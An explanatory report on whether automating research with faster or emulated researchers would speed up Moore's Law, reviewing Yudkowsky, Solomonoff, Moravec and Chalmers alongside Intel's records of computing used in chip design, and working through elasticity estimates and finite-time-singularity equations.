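# Faster researchers and Moore's Law: how automating research would change the pace of hardware progress

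## The question and the terms it needs

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny switches from which engineers build a chip's circuits. The industry kept close to that pace for about half a century. Engineers' computers became many thousands of times faster in that time, but a chip designer in 2005 thought no faster than one in 1965, so the whole record of Moore's Law comes from researchers who thought at a constant speed. Would chips have improved faster if the researchers had thought faster too? Writers on AI have argued over this since the 1980s, mostly as a thought experiment, but the question has become less hypothetical as AI systems have spread into research.

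The question has two versions, which people often confuse. In the first, human engineers use much faster computers. Their simulations finish sooner, but they still read, argue and have ideas at the old pace. In the second, the researchers are software running on the chips they design. When a new generation of chips runs twice as fast, they do two years of thinking in one calendar year and use it to design the next generation.

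In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained the difference with an example about savings. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a single bond that pays $500 a year, so their income rises to $100,500 and stays there. Someone else holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest and reinvests 80% of the interest, so the holding compounds at 4% a year. Adding extra money to each account and tracking later income would tell the two apart. The equivalent test for chips is to give researchers better chips than their own progress has produced and see how much sooner the next generation arrives. Yudkowsky ran this as a thought experiment with computers from 1998 and 2018. Engineers get new computers with every generation, so they are more like a saver who reinvests some share of each year's interest than the buyer of a single bond. The size of that share depends on how chip research works.

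### What doubles, and how fast

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, made the original forecast in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He expected the number of components on a single chip to double every year, reaching as many as 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he found that the forecast had come true. According to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*, he credited better photolithography (printing circuit patterns with light), larger wafers, better manufacturing processes and cleverer circuits, then slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years.

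The 1975 speech, *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, contains enough numbers for a rough breakdown of the causes of Moore's Law. Lines on a chip had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. If the gaps between the lines shrank in proportion, about 25 times as much circuitry fit in the same area. Doubling every year since 1959 meant a 65,000-fold increase in components per chip, so finer lines accounted for a large part of the increase but far from all of it. Because Moore's Law had several causes, speeding up only one of them would not have sped up the total by the same amount.

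Strictly, then, the law describes transistor counts. *The Future of Computing Performance* (National Research Council, 2011) points out that people ordinarily use it to mean the looser expectation that computers keep getting faster and cheaper. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives doubling times for the looser versions that range from twelve months to three years. The eighteen-month figure common in this debate is usually a doubling time for computing power, not for transistors.

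One of the looser versions of Moore's Law, which concerns serial speed, stopped holding around 2004. Serial speed is how fast a single processor gets through a chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. According to the National Research Council, it improved on standard test programs by more than 50% a year until about 2004, or a factor of 100 in roughly ten years. Then it slowed sharply because of heat. A chip's power consumption rises with its clock speed and with the square of its supply voltage. For decades, engineers had lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, which left room for a faster clock. By the mid-2000s they could not lower it much further, so a faster clock meant a hotter chip. The National Research Council put the growth of clock rates after 2004 at about a factor of 2 per decade. Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers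 used the new transistors to put more processors on each chip, which helps with work that splits into parallel pieces but does little for other work.

The chips that train and run AI systems rely heavily on this parallel approach. Their operations per second have doubled every 2.3 years (Rahman 2024, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*). Operations per dollar have lately grown faster. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the research institute Epoch AI added up the peak performance of the chips sold and divided the total by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. The result grew by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years).

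Three years is a short window, and growth within it was uneven, at about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to the chip designer Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A longer comparison gives a similar doubling time. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. That is 37 times the performance per dollar, or a little over five doublings in nine years, at about 1.7 years each.

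Performance per dollar also depends partly on sellers' profit margins. Nvidia sells at a high margin, while Epoch AI values Google's in-house chips at roughly what Google pays to have them made, which makes Google's chips look better on this measure. If Nvidia halved its margin, the measure would jump even though nobody had learned anything new about making chips. The measure also uses the performance listed on specification sheets, which real workloads may not reach.

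The total stock of computing power grows faster still, because buyers spend more every year as well as getting more for each dollar. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* shows that the combined computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Most of the gap between nine months and 1.7 years is due to higher spending, and very little to better engineering.

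### How a chip comes about

Three kinds of work stand behind a new chip, and the later arguments turn on which of them a faster mind could speed up.

Chip design means deciding which circuits a chip contains and how they are laid out. Engineers describe the circuits in code, simulate them to catch errors, and use software to place billions of transistors and route the wires between them. The product is a set of patterns, and nearly all of the work is thought and computation.

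Process development is working out how to manufacture smaller or better transistors reliably. Engineers choose materials, machines and a sequence of steps (laying down thin films, printing patterns, etching, heating), run test wafers through that sequence, measure the results, and adjust the process. This work also takes plenty of thinking, but it involves a lot of waiting because a modern wafer goes through many hundreds of steps and can spend months in the factory.

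Someone then has to build and run the factory. A leading-edge plant costs well over ten billion dollars and takes years to build. After it opens, the staff spend further time raising the share of chips that work.

Design and process development contribute separately to hardware progress. A reader commenting under *Sustained Strong Recursion* argued that the hard part is getting each smaller generation of circuits to work at all. Once a company can do that, the reader said, it could probably gain speed by printing last year's design at the new size. If that is right, a thousandfold speed-up in chip design alone would not remove the main obstacle. This is only a blog comment, but Moore's 1975 list gives it some support, since three of its four items concern manufacturing.

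### Researchers who run on chips

The second version of the question involves a researcher with human-level ability who runs as software, which this report calls an emulated researcher. Yudkowsky imagines human minds moved onto computers and calls them uploads, while the economist Robin Hanson writes of emulations of scanned human brains. Where the software came from hardly matters for the question about chips, but it does matter that the researcher's thinking speed depends on the hardware.

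That requires two measures of time. Subjective time is time as the researcher experiences it, and calendar time is time as everyone else measures it. A researcher running at twice human speed experiences two subjective years in one calendar year. Much larger ratios look physically possible. Yudkowsky notes that signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He calculates that a mind running a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in about half a minute, and would experience the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours.

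Physical experiments seem longer to researchers who think faster. To a researcher thinking at a hundred times human speed, the three months a test wafer spends in the factory would feel like twenty-five years. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario avoids this problem by assuming that robots and sensors speed up along with the minds, which is a strong assumption.

With two clocks there are also two ways to read the historical record. Computing power may double every so many calendar years, or every so many subjective years of research. Human researchers have always experienced one subjective year per calendar year, so, as Yudkowsky observes, all the data collected so far fit both readings equally well. Extending the historical curve therefore cannot show which reading is correct. Yudkowsky prefers the subjective one because engineers cause the progress, and the passage of calendar time does not. That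 seems right, but engineers are not the only cause, and some of the others, such as furnaces and construction crews, work at a pace set in calendar time.

The parity date is when affordable hardware can first run an emulated researcher at human speed. Before then, emulated researchers are slower than people or too expensive to be worth using. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about ten million dollars at the time, and that the price would halve about every four years, reaching about ten thousand dollars by 2025. In an afterthought, he conceded that his starting figure might have been too low by a factor of 3 to 10. At his rate of decline, a factor of 10 delays the parity date by about thirteen years.

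### Faster researchers and more researchers

Better hardware can run emulated researchers faster or run more of them. Suppose a data centre can run either 1,000 emulated researchers at human speed or 100 at ten times human speed. Both options produce 1,000 researcher-years of thought per calendar year. The results may still differ, because researchers must interpret one experiment before they can design the next. In a calendar year, the 100 fast researchers can work through ten years of such sequential steps, while the 1,000 at human speed get through only one.

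Yudkowsky writes in the 2008 post that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Solomonoff thought that two scientists working more or less independently get about twice as much done as one, but that a single machine with twice the capacity would get far more than twice as much done, because its parts could share everything, whereas human colleagues can communicate only in words. Neither had measurements, but both give reasons not to treat a researcher-year as a fixed unit that can be added up across any number of researchers.

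Machine researchers are easier to add than human ones because they can be copied. Solomonoff noted that training the first machine may be expensive, but its memory can be transferred quickly to the next. In Hanson's economic model of emulations, as Yudkowsky describes it, whoever owns computers can add skilled workers by running more copies, and the world economy ends up doubling in months without anyone in it being smarter than a human.

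The end of rapid growth in serial speed limits how fast an emulated brain can run. A brain does a huge number of things at once, so more parallel hardware can speed up an emulation as long as its work can be split further. Once each part has its own processor, adding chips of the same kind allows more emulated researchers but doesn't make them faster. The current trend in operations per dollar therefore gives some confidence that we will be able to run more emulated researchers, but it will make them faster only up to a point.

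The thought experiment keeps researchers' ability at the human level and changes only their speed. Yudkowsky himself complains that this leaves out the most interesting part of the problem. But it also makes the problem easier to analyze, because we know roughly what human engineers achieve in a year and have no such record for anything smarter.

### Who asked, and what they answered

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Solomonoff applied this general idea to computing costs in 1985, with equations in which artificial computer scientists make prices fall faster. In November 1996, Yudkowsky restated the doubling of computer power in subjective years in *Re: extropians-digest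 V1 #110*, a mailing-list reply to Hanson. Two days later he announced an essay, *Staring Into the Singularity*, that made the same argument, though by 1998 he was calling it an illustration of positive feedback and not a plausible scenario. Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) wrote out the mathematics for human researchers, for computers, and for both together. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2008.

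The question has four proposed answers. Yudkowsky's is that little would change if human engineers had faster tools. If researchers run on their own chips, the simplest calculation gives runaway growth, with each doubling taking half as much calendar time as the one before. A third view is that factories and experiments limit the pace, so hardware would improve at close to its old rate however fast anyone thought. The fourth, which Hanson had already raised in the 1996 exchange, is that each advance may make the next one harder, so the outcome would depend on whether researchers speed up faster than their problems get difficult.

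## What faster computers would have done for human chip engineers

Yudkowsky wrote *Sustained Strong Recursion* partly to answer an objection he kept hearing, that Moore's Law is already a case of computers improving themselves because chip engineers use computers. To see how much the engineers' computers matter, he imagined changing only those. He asked how much later the next generation of chips would arrive if Intel's engineers in 2008 had to work with machines from 1998, and how much sooner it would arrive if they had machines from 2018, sealed so that nobody could learn how they worked.

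His answer was "not all that much happens". If computing power normally doubled every 18 months, he expected it to double every 19 months with the old machines and every 17 with the new ones. Engineers had computers on their desks, but as far as he knew, neither the speed nor the price of computing was the bottleneck. He also guessed that Intel spent far less on computers than on salaries and factories. He had never worked at Intel and invited corrections from anyone who had.

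He also thought two answers were badly wrong. One was that engineers stuck with 1998 machines would add only as many transistors per month as the industry had added in 1998. The other was that engineers given 2018 machines would make progress ten times faster, with a doubling every 1.8 months until they caught up with those machines.

### Weak loops and strong ones

In Yudkowsky's savings example, the single bond brings a one-off gain, while reinvested interest compounds. He also considered someone who invests 0.1% of everything they earn, interest included. This is a feedback loop, since any extra income leads to extra investment from then on, but it's extremely weak. At 5% interest, the feedback alone would take about 14,000 years to double the saver's earnings, while the person who reinvests 80% of the interest on their bonds doubles their holding in about 17 years.

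Nobody in the argument denied that engineers use computers to design the chips that go into computers, so showing that this loop exists isn't very informative. They disagreed about how much a given improvement in computers speeds up the next one. Yudkowsky thought it did so only a little, and in the comments he said the same of the tools that Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer, built to make engineers more productive. Engelbart's tools helped, but not enough for his engineers to build much better tools much sooner.

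### The reply from Intel

The first commenter to object said that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines together, and that the cost would still be an insignificant part of its income. He conceded that old computers might be a real problem if engineers were simulating the physics of new chip technologies, and not just the logic of a design.

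A commenter called Jed said he had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, where he ran the AI laboratory. In his experience, more computing power sped up progress substantially, and the relationship was probably close to linear. He gave the example of critical paths, the slowest chains of circuits on a chip, which set its top speed. Engineers find them by simulating the physics of the circuits, and a better simulation lets them leave a smaller safety margin. Computing power usually limited the quality of the simulation. Jed said Intel couldn't simply replace fast processors with a larger number of slow ones, because few people could write software that ran well on many processors, and such software was much harder to change.

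Yudkowsky asked Jed to estimate the speedup. Jed preferred a slightly different thought experiment, in which Intel always has computers from ten years in the future, and guessed that design cycles would then run "hundreds of times" faster. He assumed no speedup for process development. He called this assumption very conservative, but he made it because he had never been a process designer and knew that the work needed many physical experiments that faster computers would not shorten.

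He thought Intel would use the extra speed to try stranger designs, such as chips with far more activity in parallel (only about a tenth of the devices on a chip changed state at each clock tick) or chips that computed with probabilities. Releasing the same kind of chip hundreds of times as often would make little business sense. With hundreds of times less computing power, Intel's designers would have become very cautious, kept well away from possible timing errors, and released new designs much more slowly.

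Jed was writing from experience, and his examples are specific. But he gave only a first name, and his "hundreds of times" was a quick guess. He ended his first comment by saying that he didn't really know how much difference computing made, only that Yudkowsky's claim looked wrong. He also said that progress often depended on how quickly people could try out and improve their computer tools, which supports Yudkowsky as much as Jed because that speed depends partly on the people.

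Yudkowsky thanked him and admitted he hadn't known that Intel relied so heavily on physical simulation. He did not withdraw or revise his figures of 17 and 19 months. He asked whether Moore's Law should now slow down if Intel depended on serial speed, which had almost stopped improving. Jed thought Intel could get most of what it needed from parallel machines, and that the lack of faster serial machines would hurt new kinds of simulation that broke with the assumptions in existing software. Another commenter found this too convenient, because parallel software would have to improve at just the right rate to keep Moore's Law on its old course.

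Yudkowsky closed by suggesting that if better computers strongly speed up chip research, this feedback loop could itself explain why progress has been exponential. If they speed it up only a little, something else must explain it, perhaps the market. Customers may value each doubling about equally, in which case Intel would spend whatever the next doubling required and no more.

### Computers outside Intel

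Tim Tyler, whom Yudkowsky had named as the source of the original objection, did not dispute the guess about Intel's own computers but said it was the wrong calculation. He argued that Intel's processors help Intel mostly indirectly, through the people who write its design software, make the rest of its equipment, and publish things its engineers read. If Intel alone lost ten years of progress, those people would still have their faster computers, and Intel would still benefit from their work.

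The blog post *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) went further, arguing that the workforce behind Moore's Law was not fixed, because education, machines and software have improved enormously in a century even though the human brain has barely changed. If so, the record of Moore's Law already includes whatever engineers gained from better tools, and it does not measure the output of engineers alone.

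Tyler is right that the test should cover suppliers. An Intel engineer with a 1998 workstation could still buy a lithography machine that another company had designed on 2008 workstations. But the broader argument doesn't establish how large the effect is. If better tools had strongly sped up progress and nothing had pushed the other way, doubling times would have become much shorter over the decades, and they didn't. So if the tools mattered a great deal, the problems must have become harder at a similar rate.

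### The guesses as numbers

Nobody in the thread did the following arithmetic, but it makes the answers easier to compare. Let the elasticity, ε, be the percentage by which hardware progress speeds up when its researchers get 1% more computing power as a tool. Ten years of 18-month doublings multiply computing power by about 100. Going from an 18-month doubling to a 17-month one makes progress 18/17 times as fast, or about 6% faster. For changes this large, the elasticity is a ratio of logarithms:

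ε = ln(18/17) / ln(100) ≈ 0.012

The guess of 19 months with the old machines gives almost the same value of ε. At an ε of 0.012, doubling every engineer's computing power would speed up progress by less than 1%.

Jed's design cycles speed up about as much as the computers do, so ε is about 1, but only for design. Suppose design and process development each take half of the 18 months between generations. If design becomes 100 times faster and process development stays the same, the cycle shrinks to 9 months plus about three days, and even infinitely fast design couldn't bring it below 9 months.

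| Answer | Doubling time with computers from ten years ahead | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's guess | 17 months | 0.012 |
| Design is half the cycle and runs 100 times faster | about 9 months | 0.15 |
| The speed-up Yudkowsky ruled out | 1.8 months | 0.5 |
| The whole cycle speeds up as much as Jed's design cycles | about 5 days | 1 |

Under the same model, Yudkowsky's guess of 17 months implies that engineers spend about 6% of their time, or one month in every eighteen, waiting for computers. Computers 100 times faster would save them almost all of that month.

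If slower computers made the design half of the cycle take 100 times as long, the next generation of chips would be 75 years away. Companies would shorten that delay by buying more machines, running cruder simulations and building simpler chips. Even so, losing ten years of computing progress should slow engineers a good deal more than gaining ten years would speed them up, whereas Yudkowsky's guesses of 17 and 19 months treat the two effects as about equal.

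### What the computers are for

Intel's own accounts show that chip design used a lot of computing when Yudkowsky wrote. Nallapa, Austin and colleagues (2009), in *High Performance Computing for Silicon Design*, counted 65,000 servers for design work, about 70% of Intel's servers. Each chip needed more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week for several quarters. By 2023, Intel's design engineers were running over 273 million jobs a week, each lasting from a few seconds to several days, according to Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues (2023), in *Data Center Strategy*.

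Many of these jobs check a design for mistakes before manufacturing. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post noted that testing every input to a 128-bit device would take 2^128 tests, which no computer will ever finish. Engineers can therefore always use more computing, but each additional test is less likely than the last to find an important mistake.

Transistor simulation belongs to process development, the part Jed had left out of his estimate. Stettler and Krishnapura (2016), in *Moore's Law*, describe how it changed at Intel. Until about 2006, engineers could model a transistor in two dimensions with classical physics, which took minutes or hours on a deskside workstation. Then Intel moved to three-dimensional transistors and new materials, which needed more complicated physics. Its engineers also had to simulate designs for future generations atom by atom with quantum mechanics, because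 those transistors were so small that a single stray atom could alter the current. In one of Stettler and Krishnapura's examples, calculating a single curve relating current to voltage takes about a day on 20,000 processor cores and would take nearly 15 years on one.

Those figures partly settle the argument over linking slow machines together. If the work had divided perfectly, 20,000 cores would have finished in under seven hours, so Intel lost roughly three-quarters of the computing power it used. But it got its answer in a day, which is what mattered. For most of the decade before Yudkowsky's post, one workstation could comfortably handle this part of process development, and he was closer to the truth about those years than about later ones.

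Stettler and Krishnapura say that keeping up with Moore's Law would become impossible without supercomputers. They worked for a company that sells supercomputer processors, and their article reads partly as an advertisement, so the simulation times are better evidence than their claim.

The other big use of computer time is computational lithography, the calculation of the mask patterns that print a chip. Light spreads as it passes through a mask, so a mask with the intended shapes would print distorted ones. Engineers therefore calculate altered mask shapes that will print the intended ones on the wafer. In 2009, each complex layer of an Intel chip needed 16,000 computing jobs for this. A later version of the talk, *Intel HPC environment for Silicon Design and Key Learnings* (Nallapa, Austin and colleagues, 2009), gives a range of up to 23,000. The load is much larger now. NVIDIA estimates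 that a typical set of masks takes 30 million or more hours of processor time, enough to occupy 40,000 processors for a month, and that the leading factories use tens of billions of hours a year.

### What faster machines have bought

The clearest measurement is of tape-out, the last step of design, in which engineers turn a finished layout into data for making masks. Intel's *High-Performance Computing For Silicon Design* reports that tape-out took 25 days for the company's first 65-nanometre chip. Intel then built a large computing cluster for the job, and tape-out of its first 45-nanometre chip took 10 days, even though the finer process needed more calculation. No other work on the masks can start until tape-out is done, so the cluster probably shortened the whole schedule by 15 days. That is half the month Yudkowsky allowed for all uses of computing combined, and it came from speeding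 up one step with much less than a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Krishnapura and colleagues report another gain at Intel, where matching servers more closely to the jobs they ran made product design and the checking of chip architectures 25 to 30% faster. If design is half of the cycle, that shortens the whole cycle by about 11%. However, this is a company's description of its own IT department, and faster design does not always mean that the chip comes out earlier.

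The manufacturer TSMC has since moved its mask calculations from ordinary processors to graphics chips. AnandTech's *NVIDIA's 'cuLitho' Computational Lithography Adopted By TSMC and Synopsys For Production Use* reports TSMC's figures of a 45-fold speed-up for masks with curved shapes and almost 60-fold for those with straight edges. In a press release that Design & Reuse reprinted, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, credited the change with "shortened cycle time" but did not say how much time it saved. If the calculation used to take ten days, as at Intel, speeding it up could save at most ten days of a cycle of about two years, or a little over 1%. Engineers may repeat the calculation several times while they develop a process, in which case the saving would be several times larger.

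Companies can also use faster machines to save money instead of time. A mask-correction test by Nallapa and colleagues took 11 minutes and 41 seconds on 30 servers with 2006 processors, and 10 minutes and 25 seconds on six servers with 2009 processors. Intel could have finished much sooner with 30 of the newer servers, but it presented the result as a way to use fewer servers and less power.

Over a longer period, Intel's computing grew enormously, but its chips did not arrive any faster. Stettler and Krishnapura put the growth in its design computing at 46-fold between 2004 and about the end of 2015, a doubling every two years. Computing for tape-out grew 519-fold between 2005 and 2022, by Krishnapura and colleagues' count. Yet Intel needed about sixteen years to go from its 45-nanometre process to Intel 4. Those five steps took more than three years each on average, whereas Intel had once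 managed a step every two years. Without the extra computing, it might have stalled altogether. By 2008, Jed had already noticed that chips had become hundreds of times more complex and much faster, and that the growth in computing had gone into keeping the design cycle at about its old length.

### The size of the bill

Yudkowsky guessed correctly that computing was a small expense. Intel's *Efficiency through IT Hardware, Software & Process* puts the company's entire IT spending, including office laptops, at 2.7% of revenue in 2017 and 2.3% in 2019. The 2019 spending was about $11,400 per employee, a small fraction of an engineer's salary. Intel spent roughly a fifth of its revenue on research and development in those years, so its spending on computing for chip design equalled at most about an eighth of the research budget.

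That share gives a rough, independent estimate of ε. A sensible company keeps buying computers until another dollar spent on them helps about as much as another dollar spent on engineers. Under the usual textbook assumptions, an input's share of the budget is then about equal to its elasticity. A share of one eighth would put ε at 0.125, but the true share must be lower because much of the IT spending has nothing to do with research.

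However, an input's share of the budget only shows the effect of small changes in that input. A factory may spend 2% of its budget on electricity and still stop without it. Yudkowsky had expected Intel to get by on old machines by buying more of them at trivial cost. Krishnapura and colleagues report that the cost of a unit of design computing at Intel fell by 91% between 2010 and 2022, so the work of 2022 would have cost eleven times as much at 2010 prices. If half of Intel's IT spending goes to design computing, the bill would have risen from about 1% of revenue to about 13%. Intel could probably have paid it, but only by diverting an amount equal to most of a research budget from other uses.

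The evidence suggests an ε of perhaps 0.05 to 0.15 for faster machines. Computers from ten years ahead would have cut the doubling time from 18 months to about 14 at the low end of that range and about 9 at the high end. Yudkowsky's 0.012 looks too low, mainly because one step at Intel accounted for half of it. His broader claim, that faster tools would have helped human engineers but by far less than the increase in the tools' speed, holds up better.

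### A field where progress follows the hardware

In AI research, computing power seems to matter much more. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that the performance of AI systems tends to improve at the same pace as researchers get access to faster hardware. Taken at face value, that is an elasticity of about 1. But AI programs also run on the hardware, so an old chess program plays better on a faster machine even if no one has changed its code. Moravec's pattern therefore combines better results from existing ideas with a faster supply of new ones. Only the faster supply of new ideas is comparable to what Intel's engineers get from a better workstation.

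The human limit that Jed mentioned applies to the supply of ideas in any field. Suppose a researcher's simulation takes 15 hours, and the researcher then needs an hour to study the result and decide what to try next. A computer 100 times faster cuts the simulation to nine minutes, so the researcher can do about 14 rounds of work in the time that one used to take. Another hundredfold improvement adds only about two more rounds, because nearly all of the remaining time is the researcher's hour of thinking.

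## What happens when the researchers run on the chips they design

A faster computer would speed up an emulated researcher's thinking, which it can't do for a human researcher. A chip that runs a simulation in half the time would also halve the time the emulated researcher takes to study the result and choose the next simulation. If everything else the researcher waits for speeds up as well, each generation of chips shortens the whole cycle, and the next generation arrives sooner. The argument for runaway growth is based on repeating this step.

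### From faster chips to a finite date

Suppose emulated researchers take over chip research on the parity date, when they think exactly as fast as people. They double the speed of chips in 18 months, as human engineers would have done. Then they move onto the new chips, and their next 18 months of work take nine calendar months. The doubling after that takes four and a half. Adding up all the doublings gives

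18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

The total approaches a limit of 36 months, so in this calculation the chips become infinitely fast three years after the parity date. Yudkowsky gave this sum in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He called it naive, but no more naive than expecting Moore's Law to continue at the same pace in calendar time regardless of who did the research.

The same argument works with smooth growth instead of steps. Let t be calendar time since the parity date, y the subjective time the researchers have experienced since then, and s the speed of their chips, in units where human speed is 1. If Moore's Law holds in subjective time, then

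s = e^(ky)

where k is the growth rate. For a doubling every 18 months, k is ln 2 / 18, or about 0.0385 per month. Subjective time passes at a rate equal to the speed of the chips:

dy/dt = s

Differentiating the first equation gives ds/dt = ks × dy/dt, and substituting the second gives

ds/dt = ks²

In ordinary exponential growth, the right-hand side would be ks. The extra s is there because the people improving the chips now work s times as fast. Starting from s = 1, the solution is

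s = 1 / (1 − kt)

This curve is a hyperbola, and it reaches infinity at t = 1/k, which is about 26 months. Mathematicians call that a finite-time singularity.

The two calculations differ by ten months because they assume the researchers get faster chips at different times. In the sum, researchers work at the old speed until a whole generation is finished, then all upgrade at once. In the equation, every small improvement speeds them up immediately, so the first doubling takes 13 months instead of 18. Each later doubling is shorter in the same proportion, and so is the total. Chips arrive in generations, so the sum is closer to how the industry works, but it still assumes that new chips reach every researcher the moment the design work ends.

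After ten doublings in the smooth version, less than 19 hours remain before the curve reaches infinity, and the next doubling is due in about nine hours. Solomonoff warned in 1985 that such infinities usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, agrees, but adds that a hyperbola may still describe a very large rise in capability before it fails, even if the rise is over quickly. He also argues that the curve can reach infinity only if the time for one turn of the loop shrinks towards zero, which he thinks is very unlikely.

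The first few doublings matter more in practice. The first three would take 31.5 months by the stepwise sum, compared with 54 months for human engineers. That would be a large acceleration even if no more doublings followed.

### The earlier versions

Solomonoff reached a similar curve by a different route. His machine researchers do not think faster as hardware improves. Instead, a fixed yearly budget buys more of them as they get cheaper. He let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the original human community as 1. He let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending:

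dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation describes how the community grows as money buys machines. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the community's size. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of the original size would halve the price of computing every four years.

With R = 1, the first year's spending at starting prices buys as much research capacity as the whole human community, and c reaches infinity in a little over four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth between 21 and 22. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because the community buys most of its machines near the end, when they cost very little.

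Solomonoff's forecast used the middle case. He expected 10,000 machines with the computing power of a brain to cost $100 million by 2025, and assumed further spending of $10 million a year. He predicted at least hundredfold growth over the following 11 years, not infinite growth. He worried about the assumption that computing costs would keep falling steadily, because earlier falls had needed one radically new technology after another, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He wrote that we have only "a faith based on performance of the past" for technologies that nobody had yet discovered.

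In his 1996 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky attributed faster hardware progress to the researchers' speed rather than to spending. He argued that computing power doubles every two years until computer researchers reach human equivalence, then every two subjective years, so it reaches infinity four years after that point. He claimed that this growth would outrun any task, however its difficulty grew, without any increase in intelligence. Hanson replied that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that it would double every two subjective years. The claim about "any task" was certainly too strong, as Moravec's equations would show.

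Two years later, Yudkowsky conceded that nothing justified extending the 18-month doubling forever, or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. But he thought the scenario was pessimistic about the pace of progress, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and greater intelligence, and he defended it as a "least-case argument".

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the idea its usual name, the "speed explosion", and distinguished it from the intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. He also described a case that combines them, in which each machine takes two subjective years to build a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Infinitely many generations would then fit within four calendar years. The tenth successor would be 1,024 times as fast as the first machine and about 2.6 times as intelligent, assuming, as Chalmers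 does, that intelligence can be measured on such a scale.

Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the speed explosion, but Solomonoff's equations better fit the "population explosion" of AI researchers that Chalmers describes in a footnote. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinities. He concludes only that human thinking is probably far from the physical limits, so both speed and intelligence might far exceed human levels in a fairly short time.

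### What Yudkowsky assumed, and what he believed

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined the whole human population running on the chips, not just the chip designers but also the customers who buy the chips and the investors who pay for the factories. He also assumed that robots and sensors improve as fast as the chips, that the technology has not reached its physical limits, and that the emulated brains can use parallel hardware to think faster. He described the result as running today's economy on the chips it produces. If robots and sensors turned out to be the limit, he would use their rate of improvement in the equation instead of the chips'.

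He also said that the scenario was "not the tiniest bit realistic". He expected people to run more copies as computing got cheaper, to pay extra for faster ones and, above all, to try to make the emulated minds more intelligent. He admitted that he had no account of how a civilization would come to run on its own computers. In the comments, Hanson called the model extremely stark and said that it left out parts that even the simplest growth models usually include.

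In 2013, Yudkowsky conceded that real progress might not look even roughly hyperbolic before it reached physical limits. He defended the weaker claim that researchers who could use their progress to speed themselves up would improve chips much faster than people had. For progress to stay at its old pace, he argued, chips would have to become suddenly harder to improve just as the new researchers started work, which would be a strange coincidence. If the difficulty had instead been rising smoothly, and steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers should never have managed exponential progress.

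The point about coincidence seems right. The point about human engineers is weaker because it relies on the assumption that the human effort behind Moore's Law was roughly constant. A growing research workforce could have hidden a steep rise in difficulty.

Yudkowsky also tested how strong the feedback was by imagining that the researchers were given chips from six doublings ahead, without the knowledge of how to make them. The researchers would run 64 times as fast, and so would their progress per calendar year. They might notice only that the planets moved more slowly across the sky. With an 18-month doubling time, each doubling of their own technology would take under nine days, and they would learn to make the donated chips themselves in about seven weeks.

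Yudkowsky guessed that giving human engineers chips from ten years ahead, which are about 100 times faster, would shorten the doubling time from 18 months to 17. If the researchers were emulations running on those chips, it would fall to between five and six days. This scenario assumes an elasticity of 1.

His equation also works for a history less smooth than Moore's Law. It takes the course human engineers would have followed and replaces their calendar years with subjective years. Yudkowsky imagined that chips would have stopped improving for ten years after 2020, until someone made a difficult breakthrough. If emulated researchers reached that obstacle while running at 64 times human speed, they would still need ten subjective years to get past it, but this would take only about 57 calendar days. If they reached it on the parity date, it would take ten calendar years. Both figures assume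 that the stall ends through thinking, or through work that speeds up along with thinking.

### How slow progress can be and still run away

Moravec let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of computers, and assumed at first that V = e^W, so each addition to knowledge multiplies speed. He reasoned that the gains from independent advances multiply. A better algorithm might halve the work, a better processor design might get twice the computation from the same circuits, and a better manufacturing method might fit twice as many circuits into the same space. Speed then follows Moore's Law if people add knowledge at a steady rate, and the hyperbola if computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed.

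He then called this assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often replaces old knowledge or weakens its effect. He tried relationships in which speed rises more slowly with knowledge, and was surprised that most of them still gave a singularity. One example was V = W², where the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. Growth became exponential only when he weakened the relationship to V = W.

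The table shows some of his cases as successive doublings, which makes the reason easier to see. In every case, the first doubling takes 18 months and the researchers upgrade after each doubling.

| Speed as a function of knowledge | Subjective months for the first four doublings | Calendar months for the same doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = e^W | 18, 18, 18, 18 | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | 3 years |
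| V = W² | 18, 25, 36, 51 | 18, 13, 9, 6.4 | about 5 years |
| V = e^√W | 18, 54, 90, 126 | 18, 27, 22.5, 15.8 | 9 years |
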